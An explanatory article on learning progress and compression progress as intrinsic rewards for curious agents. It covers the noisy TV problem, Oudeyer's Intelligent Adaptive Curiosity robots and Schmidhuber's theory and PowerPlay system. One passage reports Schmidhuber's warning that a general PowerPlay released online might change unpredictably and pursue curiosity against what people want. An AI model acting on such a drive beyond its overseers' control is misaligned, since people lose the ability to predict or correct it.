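# Learning progress and compression progress as general drives for open-ended discovery

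## What learning progress and compression progress measure

Learning progress and compression progress both measure how much a learning system is improving. Learning progress is the rate at which a learner's error falls, or its success rises, on a given kind of activity. Compression progress is the number of bits that an improved compressor saves when it re-encodes data the agent already holds. Since 1991, researchers have built artificial agents that use a measure like these as their reward, which makes the agents seek out whatever they are currently getting better at, without anyone specifying in advance what they should find. Advocates think such a reward could drive discovery in any domain indefinitely, in a system that is target-free, meaning that no task, end state or score is fixed in advance as the goal. Critics doubt that such a system is really target-free.

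### Reward from the agent's own learning

These agents belong to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a number (the reward) and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The reward normally comes from outside, as points in a video game or a signal for reaching the exit of a maze. Cloos, Norelli and colleagues observe in *Is this machine playing?* (2026) that even the newest agents mostly acquire skills through demonstrations, engineered rewards or training on particular tasks. An agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own learning or experience, not from success at a task set from outside.

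The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (2022), a survey, describes it as doing something for its inherent satisfaction, and adds that a motive can have an internal source and still be extrinsic. For example, a robot might give itself a point for every step towards its charger. Its motive is extrinsic because it moves in order to reach the charger, even though it computes the reward internally.

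One practical reason to use intrinsic reward is to save human work. Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) point out in *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* that a robot capable of lifelong learning should eventually manage thousands of tasks, and that somebody would otherwise have to design a reward function and a graded series of easier versions for each one. Engineers often add a weighted amount of intrinsic reward to an outside reward so that the agent keeps exploring while outside rewards are rare. The claim about endless discovery instead concerns agents whose outside reward is always zero.

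### The noisy TV

The obvious intrinsic reward is surprise. The agent has a model that predicts its next observation, and it receives a reward proportional to the model's error. The agent then goes where its model is poor, which ought to be where it has most to learn. Schmidhuber (2010) recounts in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* that his first curious agents, in 1990, worked this way.

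Prediction error can work well as a reward on its own. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents with prediction error as their only reward in 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari games. With one way of encoding the screen, the agents scored more game points than a randomly acting agent in 75% of the Atari games.

An agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck when something in its environment is random. If it watches a television showing static, it can never learn to predict the next frame, so its error never falls, it keeps receiving reward, and it stays there. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem. Burda and colleagues tested it by putting a television that the agent could control inside a 3D maze, and concluded that an agent that can produce randomness can reward itself without making any progress.

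A short piece of mathematics shows why this happens. Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*, measure surprise as the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. For an ideal Bayesian predictor, they prove that

expected surprise = information gain + irreducible noise.

Information gain is what the agent learns from an observation about how its environment works. It shrinks as the agent learns, but the noise term doesn't. If the agent already knows that a coin is fair, each toss produces one bit of surprise and no information gain, so an agent rewarded for surprise could keep tossing the coin forever.

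The noise also does not have to be fundamentally random. Oudeyer and colleagues describe a robot that discovers it can run fast into a wall. The bounce obeys classical mechanics, but the robot would need perfect knowledge of its own body and the wall to predict it, so for this robot the bounce is effectively noise. A robot rewarded for prediction error might therefore keep hitting the wall.

### Learning progress

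The remedy is to reward the change in error and ignore its level. In the version that Oudeyer and colleagues used, the agent averages its recent prediction errors, then compares that average with the one from a little earlier:

learning progress = average error in the earlier window − average error in the recent window.

They typically averaged over about 25 errors, because single errors fluctuate, and set the two windows 15 predictions apart. Both windows also need to cover the same kind of activity. If a robot switches from predicting another robot's movements to predicting a blank wall, its error will drop sharply even though it has learned nothing.

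Suppose an agent can choose among four activities, a set-up that Oudeyer (2018), in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, uses to illustrate the idea. Its average errors over two successive windows are these:

| Activity | Earlier error | Recent error | Learning progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching noise | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| A mastered activity | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| An easy activity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
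| A hard activity | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.05 |

An error-seeker chooses the noise because its recent error, 0.70, is the highest. That error will stay at 0.70, so the error-seeker never switches to another activity. A progress-seeker chooses the easy activity, where error has just fallen by 0.20.

Suppose error on the easy activity keeps falling, to 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.03. Progress there is now 0.10, then 0.05, then 0.02. The hard activity still offers progress of about 0.05 per window, so the agent switches to it slightly before it has eliminated the last errors on the easy one. The agent can only discover that progress by trying the hard activity now and then, which is why Oudeyer has it choose partly at random. Once the hard activity levels off too, every entry in the last column is zero and the agent has no preference until something new turns up.

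The designer's choice of error scale affects the ranking. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) computes progress from the logarithm of the error. On that scale, a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 counts as much as a fall from 0.40 to 0.20, because both halve the error. With raw error, the first fall would count only a twentieth as much as the second.

Rewarding progress largely solves the noisy TV problem, though the simplest version has a weakness. In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) built a 30-by-30 grid in which half the cells always show the same pattern of 200 black or white pixels and the other half show a new random pattern on every visit. They trained the same predictor under different rewards for 35,000 steps, then measured its error on the learnable half. The agent rewarded for prediction error settled in the random half within the first few thousand steps and finished with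 an error of 7.11. Guessing grey for every pixel gives about 7.07, so its predictor had learned essentially nothing.

An agent rewarded for improvement on the observation it had just made, measured by comparing the error before and after a single update, did far better, scoring 2.94. But a random walk did better still, at 2.35. Each method had only five runs, scores varied a good deal between runs, and a random walk does unusually well on a grid with no obstacles. Still, the result weakens the case for this simple version of learning progress. Bhaskara and Wang attribute it to the noise in a single before-and-after comparison. Their own method uses a second network to estimate how low the error on each transition could eventually go, and rewards the agent for the gap between the present error and that estimate. It scored 1.86.

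Hou and colleagues also measure progress by comparing the new error with a learned estimate of the old one. In one test, a simulated car explores a valley and is scored on how much of the range of positions and speeds it visits. Without noise, the agent rewarded for progress covered 76.5% of that range, and an agent rewarded for prediction error covered 90.9%. When they added an action that replaces the true observation with a random one, coverage fell to 67.0% for the progress agent and 12.8% for the error agent. So prediction error can be the better guide when everything is learnable, and the case for using progress depends on environments where some things can't be learned.

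### Compression progress

Prediction and compression are closely related because better predictions make it possible to store what happened in fewer bits. If a predictor gives an event a probability of one half, a good code can record that event in one bit. An event assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, turns this into a reward. Let C(compressor, data) be the number of bits a compressor needs for the data. The agent keeps its whole history of actions and observations, some learning algorithm improves the compressor, and the agent receives

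compression progress = C(old compressor, data) − C(new compressor, data).

Both compressors have to be run on the same data. The history keeps growing, so if each compressor were run on the history as it stood at its own time, the difference between their results would reflect the data added since as well as what the agent had learned.

For example, take a history of 1,000 binary digits in which 0 and 1 alternate. A compressor that doesn't use the pattern stores all 1,000 bits. A better one stores an instruction to write "01" 500 times, which might take 40 bits. An agent that improves from the first compressor to the second gets a reward of 960, the number of bits saved. It gets no further reward for the same history unless it finds a way to compress it more. The same rule covers both of the cases that Schmidhuber calls boring. A dark room soon gives no reward because there is nothing left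 to save, and white noise gives none because no compressor can shorten it.

Those 40 bits include the instruction itself. If they didn't, an agent could cheat by memorising, because a predictor that contains the entire history predicts it perfectly without having found any regularity in it. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, treat counting the model's size as a real difference between the two measures. Compression progress counts the size of the model plus the size of whatever the model fails to explain, while learning progress normally ignores the size of the model.

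Compression progress can also occur without any action, when the agent finds a new regularity in old data. Because it is measured over the agent's whole history, it penalizes forgetting. If the agent saves ten bits on today's data but loses thirty on last month's, the result is a net loss, whereas a learning-progress reward measured only on the current activity would show a gain.

However, the full calculation requires a lot of computation because it tests two compressors on the agent's entire history, which grows for as long as the agent lives. Schmidhuber says that practical implementations up to 2010 had looked only at parts of that history. Such systems compute something closer to learning progress than the full formula does.

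### Prediction, competence and information

So far, progress has meant reducing prediction error, but it can also mean getting better at doing things. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey of agents that set and pursue their own goals, distinguishes knowledge-based motivation, which is about prediction, from competence-based motivation, which is about control. For example, a robot may accurately predict that its throw will fall short of the basket. Its prediction error and its success rate are then both close to zero, so only a competence measure gives it anything to gain by practising. Likewise, *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), another survey, notes that a place an agent has visited many times is no longer interesting as a source of knowledge, but stays interesting for competence as long as the agent is still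 getting faster at reaching it.

Absolute learning progress, a variant used for competence, is the size of the recent change in success, whether success rose or fell. If an agent's success at stacking blocks falls from 80% to 60%, its ordinary learning progress is −20 points and it turns to other tasks, but its absolute learning progress is 20 points, so an agent using that measure returns to practise what it is forgetting.

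Schmidhuber doesn't think the line between knowledge and competence is fundamental. He argues in the 2010 paper that testing a skill and testing knowledge both require comparing a predicted outcome with an actual one. This is fair if the predictor also predicts whether the agent will reach its goals. In a working system, though, the designer decides which comparison to score, and the robot at the basket will behave quite differently depending on the choice.

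Information gain is a third quantity, though people often use the term interchangeably with learning progress. It measures how far an observation moves an agent's probabilities over hypotheses (the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the old probabilities to the new ones). Suppose an agent gives even odds to a coin being fair or having two heads, and the coin comes up tails. Tails rules out the two-headed coin, so the agent gains one bit. But because the coin is fair, the agent's guesses about each toss are wrong half the time both before and after this observation. Its learning progress, measured by its error rate, is therefore zero.

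Under stronger assumptions, Hou and colleagues prove that their reward is zero exactly when information gain is zero. They assume a particular form for the noise and a model that can be identified from its errors. Elmoznino and colleagues study an increasingly common kind of predictor, a sequence model that learns from examples in its input without changing its weights. They show that no reward calculated from finitely many of its predictions equals information gain in every environment. Much of the appeal of learning progress for robots is that it needs only a list of errors, whereas information gain requires the agent to start with a set of hypotheses.

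### What every such system needs

Whichever measure the designer picks, nothing happens until four things are in place:

- a learner, meaning the whole system that improves with experience, including its architecture, learning rule, memory and computing budget;
- a predictor, the part of the learner whose errors or code lengths go into the reward (where the reward is for competence, a test of success does this job);
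- a task space, the set of tasks, goals or situations the agent can choose among, as its sensors, actions and descriptions define it;
- a rule that turns reward into action.

Schmidhuber's 2010 list differs slightly and includes a world model, an algorithm that improves the model, a reward that measures the improvement, and a separate reinforcement learner that acts on the reward. It leaves out the task space, which the agent's sensors and actions determine implicitly.

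In his example of the action rule, every red box contains a new pattern that is easy to learn, and every blue box contains white noise. The agent can learn to open the next unopened red box, even though it has never seen what is inside. Predicting future progress from past progress is harder than it looks. Herrmann and Schmidhuber point out that progress measures mostly show what an agent gained after it has done the computation, whereas an agent choosing what to do next needs a forecast. The forecast also goes out of date, because the agent makes no further progress on what it has just learned.

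### Kolmogorov complexity, priors and inductive bias

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that outputs it on a chosen universal computer. It is the limit on how far any compressor can shrink the string. The digits of π have low complexity because a very short program can print any number of them, even though they look random and a statistical learner would never predict them better than chance. A typical random string has no description much shorter than itself. Changing the computer changes the complexity by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string, though for short strings that constant can be large. No algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. A real compressor provides only an upper bound, and it makes progress only on the regularities it can find.

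A prior is the set of probabilities that a learner assigns to possible data or worlds before it has observed anything. The most general one in this literature is a weighted mixture of all the probability distributions that a program can compute, which no actual machine can evaluate. Another, the Speed Prior, gives low probability to worlds that take a long time to compute. Herrmann and Schmidhuber find that different priors also lead to different predictions of future progress from the same record of past compression.

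Inductive bias includes everything that makes a learner favour some patterns over others before it has seen the data, such as its prior, its architecture, its learning rule and the way it encodes its inputs. A predictor that can only fit straight lines will make progress on a steady trend but not on a repeating cycle. In experiments by Burda and colleagues, agents did badly across the board when they predicted raw pixels, but often did well when they predicted an encoded version of the same images, even one from a fixed network with random weights. Oudeyer and colleagues add that a robot's learning biases are often unintuitive, so a task that looks easier to its designer can be harder for the robot.

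### Four positions

Schmidhuber holds that compression progress is a universal drive that explains science, art and humour in people and could produce the same kind of open-ended discovery in machines. Oudeyer and others in developmental robotics, which builds robots that learn somewhat as infants do, hold that an agent seeking learning progress will organise its own development from simple activities to complex ones, without a hand-written curriculum. Sceptics answer that a designer still chose the learner, the predictor and the task space, and that these choices reflect the designer's aims. Others take a middle position. They value progress as a way to divide effort among goals and accept that the purposes behind the goals may come from people. According to *From Language to Drives* (2026), those purposes do come from people in most developmental systems.

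## The case for compression progress as a universal drive

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber makes the broadest claim for rewarding progress. He expects some machines driven by compression progress to become scientists, artists or comedians. His theory began with the narrower problem of how a program should choose its own training examples.

### From error to improvement

Around 1990, researchers often gave a control program a world model, a network that predicts the next input from the current input and action. Many trained the model on randomly chosen actions. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, objected that random actions waste time on things the model already predicts well and on things it is unlikely to learn to predict better.

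In 1990 he had rewarded the controller for the model's errors, expecting the reward for each surprise to shrink as the model learned. This fails on the noisy TV problem, because the model can never learn to predict random noise and the reward persists. Rewarding error also doesn't put easy material before hard material, which requires some estimate of how difficult each thing will be to learn.

The 1991 system therefore learned to predict the effects of its own learning. A second network estimated how large the world model's error would be in each situation. Both networks learned after every step, and the controller received the fall in estimated error as its reward. A standard reinforcement-learning method used this reward to steer the agent towards situations expected to produce more such falls.

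An alternative design used a second network to predict how training would change the model's output. If a signal is randomly +1 or −1, each observation moves the model's prediction up or down, but these changes cancel on average. The second network therefore learns to predict almost no change, and the agent gets almost no reward for watching the signal.

The experiment used a simulated world with 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. Schmidhuber measured the world model's error only on the deterministic reactions. This error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the agent soon concentrated on the states where the model could still improve. The result is good evidence for choosing examples by expected improvement, but we can't conclude much about open-ended discovery from it, because the world was tiny and random search was the only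 baseline.

Later systems measured progress differently. A 1995 version rewarded information gain. Schmidhuber's 2010 overview describes a system he built between 1997 and 2002 from two competing modules. Either module could write a program, propose running it as an experiment, and bet on the result. If the other module predicted a different result, the system ran the program and transferred reward from the loser to the winner. A module could therefore gain reward from regularities that its opponent had not yet found, but not once both modules could predict them. Running programs also took time, which lowered the reward per unit of time and so favored short experiments.

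### Beauty and interestingness

*Developmental Robotics, Optimal Artificial Curiosity, Creativity, Music, and the Fine Arts* (Schmidhuber, 2006) turned these designs into a general framework that measures progress on the agent's whole history. *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention, Curiosity & Creativity* (Schmidhuber, 2007) summed up the agent's goal as maximizing "the first derivative of subjective beauty".

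Both beauty and interest have technical meanings here. Let D be some data, such as a melody, and let O(t) be an observer at time t, including everything the observer's compressor has learned so far. Then

B(D, O(t)) = −(number of bits that O needs at time t to encode D).

B is subjective beauty. Among things that an observer regards as comparable, the most beautiful is the one with the shortest code. Without the condition about comparability, a blank page would beat every drawing. Interestingness is the rate at which beauty increases. If time passes in steps, this is

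I(D, O(t)) = B(D, O(t)) − B(D, O(t−1)).

(The 2008 paper loosely makes beauty proportional to the number of bits. The 2010 paper supplies the minus sign, without which learning would make things uglier.)

Suppose a listener needs 1,000 bits to encode a melody at first, 600 after a second hearing, 590 after a third and still 590 after a fourth. Its beauty goes from −1,000 to −600, −590 and −590. Its interest is 400 on the second hearing, 10 on the third and zero on the fourth. By the fourth hearing, the melody is as beautiful to the listener as it has ever been, but no longer interesting.

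Faces are an example of how beauty can depend on what the observer has seen before. An observer can store many faces efficiently by keeping one prototype and recording how each face differs from it. Faces near the prototype then need fewer bits and should look more beautiful. Schmidhuber suggests that many people prefer faces similar to their own because their prototypes include the face they see in the mirror every day.

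### How the parts work together

Schmidhuber's papers also describe what each of the four ingredients on his 2010 list has to do in a working agent.

The world model can be anything that predicts or compresses the history, such as a three-dimensional simulation of a room. For this simulation, the code length is the number of bits needed to describe the simulated shapes plus the number needed to correct wrong predictions. Adding a table to the simulation lengthens the description, but is worthwhile if it shortens the corrections by more.

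The learning algorithm searches for such changes. It may work much more slowly than the agent acts, and Schmidhuber suggests doing some of this work during "sleep". It doesn't need to find the best model, since any measurable improvement earns a reward.

The reward should compare both compressors on the same history. Suppose the old compressor needed 500 bits for everything up to yesterday and would need 620 with today's observations added. The agent learns something, and the new compressor needs only 560 bits for the same longer history, a saving of 60. If the agent instead compared yesterday's 500 bits with today's 560, it would record a loss of 60 and penalize itself despite having learned something.

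The reinforcement learner has the hardest task. A reward may arrive long after the action that led to it, and every source of reward runs out as the agent learns, so a good learner has to predict the decline. It should also pass through dull situations to reach interesting ones. Schmidhuber criticizes the robot system of Oudeyer and colleagues for looking only one step ahead, which would make it choose a small reward now over many large ones later.

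### Physics, art, music and jokes

Schmidhuber's main example from science is gravity. An observer who has recorded many falling apples could store every position separately. Newton's law reduces the total because the observer needs to store only the law, which is short, the starting conditions and the errors in the law's predictions. Some observations, such as part of the slow rotation of Mercury's orbit, don't fit Newton's law and take extra bits to store. Einstein's general relativity accounts for many of these deviations, which reduces the total again. Schmidhuber calls an unusually large saving a discovery. No general method can find the shortest program for a set of data, so physicists have to proceed in steps, each time looking for a law that compresses the observations better than the best one so far.

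This example comes closest to a real explanation. One can write a law and a table of measurements as code and count the bits, so the theory gives a reason why Newton's law was progress and Einstein's was further progress. Schmidhuber also says that physicists, when they aren't seeking outside rewards, are simply following their compression drive, but counting bits doesn't establish what motivates them.

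Schmidhuber's account of humour starts from a remark that four big F's drive living things: feeding, fighting, fleeing and mating. The reader expects another word beginning with F, so "mating" takes extra bits to encode. A moment later, the reader uses existing knowledge to see how the word fits the pattern. The whole remark then becomes easier to encode, and Schmidhuber identifies the fun with the bits saved. A random last word would be just as surprising, but it wouldn't be funny because no later insight would shorten the code.

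Schmidhuber argues that a listener shouldn't choose a song they have just heard ten times in a row, because it has become too predictable, or one with completely unfamiliar rhythm and tonality, because it seems arbitrary. A suitable song contains something new but is familiar enough for the listener to pick it up quickly. He uses the same idea to explain why Arnold Schönberg's twelve-tone music is less popular than pop music but appeals more to people who have studied its principles.

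Schmidhuber also made art to illustrate the theory. One drawing shows a butterfly and a vase with a flower. Every line is part of a circle, and a simple rule generates the circles. Wherever two circles of equal size touch or cross, that point becomes the centre of one new circle of the same size and another of half the size. He reports that people who understand the rule tend to appreciate the drawing more than those who don't.

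The cases from music, art and humour are only illustrations, because nobody measured how many bits a listener or reader needed to encode the work before and after learning from it. Without that measurement, the theory can fit almost any taste, since a song someone finds dull can always be called too familiar or too difficult for them. Schmidhuber wrote in 2008 that the principle "informally explains" these things, and he proposed a test in which people would try to predict sequences containing hidden patterns and report how much they enjoyed it. If the theory is right, enjoyment should peak when their predictions are improving fastest and disappear when the predictions are perfect or have stopped improving.

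He did cite one quantitative result about people. In 2005, Pierre Baldi and Laurent Itti found that a measure of information gain accounted for some patterns of human visual attention better than certain earlier approaches. Their measure dealt with single events, though, so the result bears only indirectly on a drive to compress a lifetime of experience.

### The grounds for universality

The argument that the drive is universal, which doesn't depend on these illustrations, begins with the point that an agent can record anything it experiences as data. This data can include its actions and the results of its calculations as well as what its sensors detect. An agent that tries to compress its movements has a reason to invent new dances, even without sensory feedback. An agent that records its calculations could discover a law about a sequence of numbers without observing the outside world.

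Schmidhuber thinks that storing the whole record of a lifetime is realistic. He assumes a lifetime of 3 × 10⁹ seconds and a brain with 10¹⁴ synapses, half of them available for raw data at up to 6 bits each. Such a brain could store about 100,000 bits per second, which he compares to a film of reasonable resolution.

Any regularity can shorten a code. If data points fall into clusters, the agent can store the centre of each cluster and a small correction for each point. If an image contains copies of the same shape, it can store the shape once. The designer therefore doesn't have to list the kinds of pattern that count, and the same reward applies to planets, melodies and proofs. This holds in principle, but Schmidhuber accepts that an agent will stop putting effort into patterns its compressor can't detect.

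With compression progress, what counts as interesting also changes every time the agent learns something, without help from a designer. Schmidhuber contrasts this with Douglas Lenat's discovery program EURISKO, which had a preprogrammed measure of what was interesting. As EURISKO produced new concepts with human help, that measure became less and less appropriate, and the program stagnated. Because what counts as interesting changes with learning, the theory doesn't need the fixed ideal ratio of order to complexity that earlier writers on aesthetics had looked for.

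Finally, the theory separates the goal from the means of reaching it. For any given compressor, the best possible curious behaviour is the one that maximizes the expected sum of all future intrinsic rewards. Schmidhuber points to two theoretical systems that could pursue this goal. One is AIXI, by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which weighs all computable environments and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it exactly. The other is Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine, which rewrites part of its code when it can prove that the change will help. A computer could run it, but possibly with an enormous slowdown. These systems show that the goal is well defined in a very wide range of worlds, but not how much a real machine could achieve. Schmidhuber says that practical systems have to rely on approximations.

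### PowerPlay

Schmidhuber (2011), in *POWERPLAY*, proposes a more practical way for a system to keep setting itself new problems. PowerPlay searches for a new task and a new version of its problem solver at the same time. Each candidate program has to do three things within a time limit:

1. invent a task;
2. modify the current solver;
3. show that the old solver fails at the task, and that the modified solver succeeds at it and at every earlier task.

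PowerPlay accepts the first pair that passes, stores it and starts again. A task can also be to solve old problems with less time or storage, so compressing existing solutions can count as a task. The system alternates between adding skills and simplifying the ones it has, depending on which it can do sooner.

"Simplest" here means quickest to find and check. In one version, the search gives more running time to programs with a higher prior probability, such as shorter ones, and doubles the overall time limit whenever they all fail. Checking old skills could take longer as they accumulate, so PowerPlay records which parts of the solver each task uses and, after a change, retests only the affected tasks. It therefore favors small changes that disturb few earlier skills.

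Schmidhuber argues that such a system won't invent trivial tasks forever, for two reasons. First, a solver that generalizes soon runs out of trivial tasks that count as new. Once it can copy any input to its output, for example, copying one more input is no longer a new task. Second, if the system adds a separate piece of code for each new task, it eventually runs out of storage and has to find code that serves several tasks. He compares the process to Kurt Gödel's result that any sufficiently powerful consistent system of axioms leaves some true statement unprovable. Adding that statement as an axiom gives a stronger system, which has unprovable statements of its own.

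PowerPlay drops part of the original theory to be practical. It takes the easiest next step without planning ahead, so a run of easy tasks may delay harder and more valuable ones. It may discard much of the agent's history and keep only a list of solved tasks. Its basic form checks only whether the agent can solve a new task without losing old skills, whereas compression progress measures how much the agent has gained. A later variant penalizes the use of time and storage, and allows some forgetting if overall performance improves.

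In the first of two tests in *First Experiments with POWERPLAY* (Srivastava, Steunebrink and Schmidhuber, 2012), a small neural network labelled points in a square as 0 or 1. The system could either simplify the network or find a point and teach the network to give it the opposite label. At first the boundary between the two labels became a straight line, because the system favoured simplicity. As the list of learned points grew, a straight line could no longer fit them all, and the boundary became increasingly curved. Srivastava and colleagues describe this as a new developmental stage. But each new label was the reverse of what the network had just answered, so the complexity came from a growing list of exceptions and reflected nothing in an outside world.

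In the second test, a network moved a small window, sharp at its centre and blurred at its edges, over a photograph of the city of Lugano. For each new task, the network received numbers identifying it and had to halt in a particular internal state, possibly after moving the window. In eight hours on an ordinary PC, the system learned to solve 340 tasks it had generated. Of these, 67 were new skills and 273 were compressions of the network.

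The system reused most of its existing weights when it learned a new skill. The network had 1,120 connections and typically used about 600 of them for a task. For each attempted skill, the system drew a number from one to fifteen and changed that many weights, but successful attempts changed only 2.9 on average. It also learned to solve several early tasks with less computation and fewer commands to the window. Srivastava and colleagues interpret the drop in commands as a sign that the network was building internal representations of its interaction with the photograph. The network may also have learned to do without the photograph, since the final test was only whether it reached the right internal state.

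These runs show that a program can keep adding tasks for hours without forgetting old ones. It is harder to judge whether the tasks were worth learning, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that people may find the network's skills difficult to interpret. They gave the network no outside tasks and left for later work the hypothesis that a system that has played this way will learn useful tasks faster. Unlike compression progress, PowerPlay counts a noisy version of an old task as a new one, at least until the solver has learned to generalize across the noise.

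### What Schmidhuber grants

According to Schmidhuber, how interesting data is depends on what the observer already knows and can learn, so the same data can be boring to one observer, fascinating to a second and meaningless to a third. He says the patterns his early programs created were new relative to the programs' own limited predictors, though not necessarily to educated adults. He thinks those programs may differ from human scientists only in degree, in their learning algorithms, experience and computing power.

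PowerPlay depends on its builder in a similar way. The user defines the sets of possible tasks and solvers, and Schmidhuber says the nature and limits of these sets, together with the search method, determine what the system does. If the sets include all computable tasks and arbitrary programs, he sees few limits beyond those of computation itself. He warns against releasing a general version on the internet, because it would keep changing in ways that are hard to predict and its curiosity might conflict with what people want.

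He also accepts that curiosity is not the whole purpose of an intelligent system. In the 2008 paper he writes that the real goal of many such systems is to solve problems others give them. An ideal learner with unlimited computing power could work out whether curiosity helps. A real agent that rarely receives outside rewards can't do this, so he proposes building the drive in. The 1990s experiments gave this some support, since curious agents sometimes collected outside rewards faster.

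The proposal assumes that the world is "benign enough", meaning that knowledge of its regularities tends to be useful later and that exploring isn't too dangerous. Schmidhuber notes that one can always design an environment where curiosity makes an agent do worse.

Despite this, he considers the reward intrinsic. He agrees that humans evolved their curiosity, but treats how it helped them survive as a separate question. Now that people have the drive, it rewards them for learning whether or not the learning helps them survive. Similarly, an engineer may install the drive in the hope of useful results, but the agent still receives its reward only for compression progress.

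## The case for learning progress as a source of open-ended development

Early experiments on artificial curiosity, including Schmidhuber's, measured how much faster a machine learned. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues point out that nobody had checked whether the machine's activities also became more complex over time, as a child's do. Oudeyer and Frédéric Kaplan, then at Sony's computer science laboratory in Paris, built robots to find out. They claim that a robot rewarded for learning progress will move on its own from simple activities to harder ones, without anyone writing a reward function for each.

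### A robot that chooses its own lessons

Infants learn to roll over, then to crawl and sit, and then to stand. Roboticists have often built such sequences by hand. To teach a robot grammar, for example, they start with sentences of a few words and add nested clauses later. A robot trained this way can learn only what someone has prepared lessons for.

Children also choose what to learn. An infant offered a toy may well prefer keys or a magazine. Adults arrange an infant's surroundings, but the infant decides what to play with and picks up skills that may later serve purposes nobody had in mind. Oudeyer and colleagues want robots to develop in the same way.

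Kaplan and Oudeyer state this ambition most strongly in *Intrinsically motivated machines*. They contrast their robots, which choose for themselves activities that suit their current abilities, with classical artificial intelligence, in which engineers impose tasks that matter to humans. They see such robots as a possible step towards machines that keep learning for life. In *R-IAC*, Baranes and Oudeyer (2009) add that the engineer of a developmental robot doesn't fully know in advance which skills the robot will learn or what they will be for.

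The robot should develop in an orderly sequence because it moves on when an easier activity stops giving progress, as in the earlier example of four activities. Kaplan and Oudeyer call a situation that currently offers the most progress a "progress niche". What counts as a niche depends on the environment and on the robot's body, sensors, predictor and what it has learned so far. A hanging toy might be a niche for one robot and not for another, or for the same robot only on one afternoon. So a designer would find it hard to write the sequence of activities in advance.

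### Comparing like with like

A robot that counts every drop in its prediction errors as learning can get trapped, because errors can also drop when it changes activity. In *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, Oudeyer and Kaplan describe a robot that bumps into walls at random, which produces high errors, and then stands still, which produces low ones. It records progress each time it stops, so it keeps alternating between the two activities without learning anything.

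*The Playground Experiment* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues, 2004) gives a similar example in which a robot facing the noisy television opens and closes its eyes. Its error drops every time it closes them, so a reward that should keep the robot away from noise can bring it back to the television.

The robot should instead compare its error with its error the last time its eyes were closed. Both errors are close to zero, so it has made no progress.

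This requires a way to decide which situations are similar. Schmidhuber's 1991 test had a fixed number of separate states, so two situations were alike if they were the same state. A robot with continuous sensors almost never gets exactly the same readings twice. Its designer could list categories, such as "gripping" and "vocalising", but the robot would then be following someone else's scheme. Oudeyer and Kaplan's system makes its own categories as it goes along.

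### How Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity works

The system is called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity, or IAC. At each step, the robot reads its sensors, chooses motor settings and predicts its next sensor readings. It then stores the original readings, the settings and the actual next readings as an example.

At the start, all the examples belong to a single region. When a region reaches a set number of examples, 250 in Oudeyer and Kaplan's first test, the program splits it in two. It makes the cut at one value of one sensor or motor channel, so that one new region might hold every example with a sound frequency below 0.67 and the other might hold the rest. The program looks for the cut that minimises

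(examples in A × variance of outcomes in A) + (examples in B × variance of outcomes in B),

where A and B are the two new regions. In other words, it tries to put examples with similar outcomes together.

Suppose a robot is predicting its distance from a toy, and a region holds 250 examples. In 80 of them the robot made a sound that brought the toy to it, so the distance was 0. In the other 170 the distance averaged 0.5, with a variance of 0.09. A cut that separates these groups scores 80 × 0 + 170 × 0.09 = 15.3. A cut on wheel speed that leaves the same mixture on both sides scores about 28.9. Without being told that sound matters, the program cuts on sound because that gives the lower score.

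Each region has its own predictor, which Oudeyer and colleagues call an expert, trained only on that region's examples. In their experiments, the expert finds the stored example closest to the present situation and predicts that example's outcome. Because the experts are separate, learning about one activity doesn't overwrite what the robot has learned about another. Small regions also keep the search fast. Oudeyer and colleagues estimate that a robot with three million examples, which would take it about 34 days to collect, could update itself and make a prediction within a few milliseconds.

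After every action, the program adds the expert's squared error to a list kept for that region. Two neighbouring errors on the list may be many actions apart, because the robot may have acted in other regions in between. The program applies the two-window formula for learning progress to this list, which gives the negative slope of the smoothed error curve. The windows hold about 25 errors each but start only 15 entries apart, so the errors they share cancel out, and the program in effect compares the newest 15 errors with the 15 from 26 visits earlier. When a region splits, each new region inherits the past errors that belong to its examples, so it has an estimate of progress from the start.

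To choose an action, the robot samples possible actions and finds the region that each one falls in. It assumes that each region will give as much progress next time as it did on the last visit, and performs the action with the highest expected progress. Some of the time, typically 35%, it acts at random. Random actions let it notice progress elsewhere. They also give neglected regions enough examples to split, which can uncover something learnable inside a region that seemed unlearnable as a whole.

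Oudeyer and colleagues explain how a standard reinforcement-learning method could take later rewards into account. They chose to look only one step ahead, which Schmidhuber objected to, so that they could separate the effects of the progress measure from those of a complicated planner.

### The sound-zone test

The first test used a simulated robot with two wheels in a room with a toy. At each step the robot set the speed of each wheel and the frequency of a sound, then tried to predict its distance from the toy. Oudeyer and Kaplan gave the toy three kinds of behaviour:

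| Sound frequency | What the toy does | Predicting the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.33 | Moves at random | Impossible |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | Stays still | Hard, because it depends on the wheel speeds |
| 0.67 to 1 | Jumps to the robot | Easy, because it is always about 0 |

The robot had no information about these zones, or even about the difference between the number that controlled the sound and the numbers that controlled its wheels.

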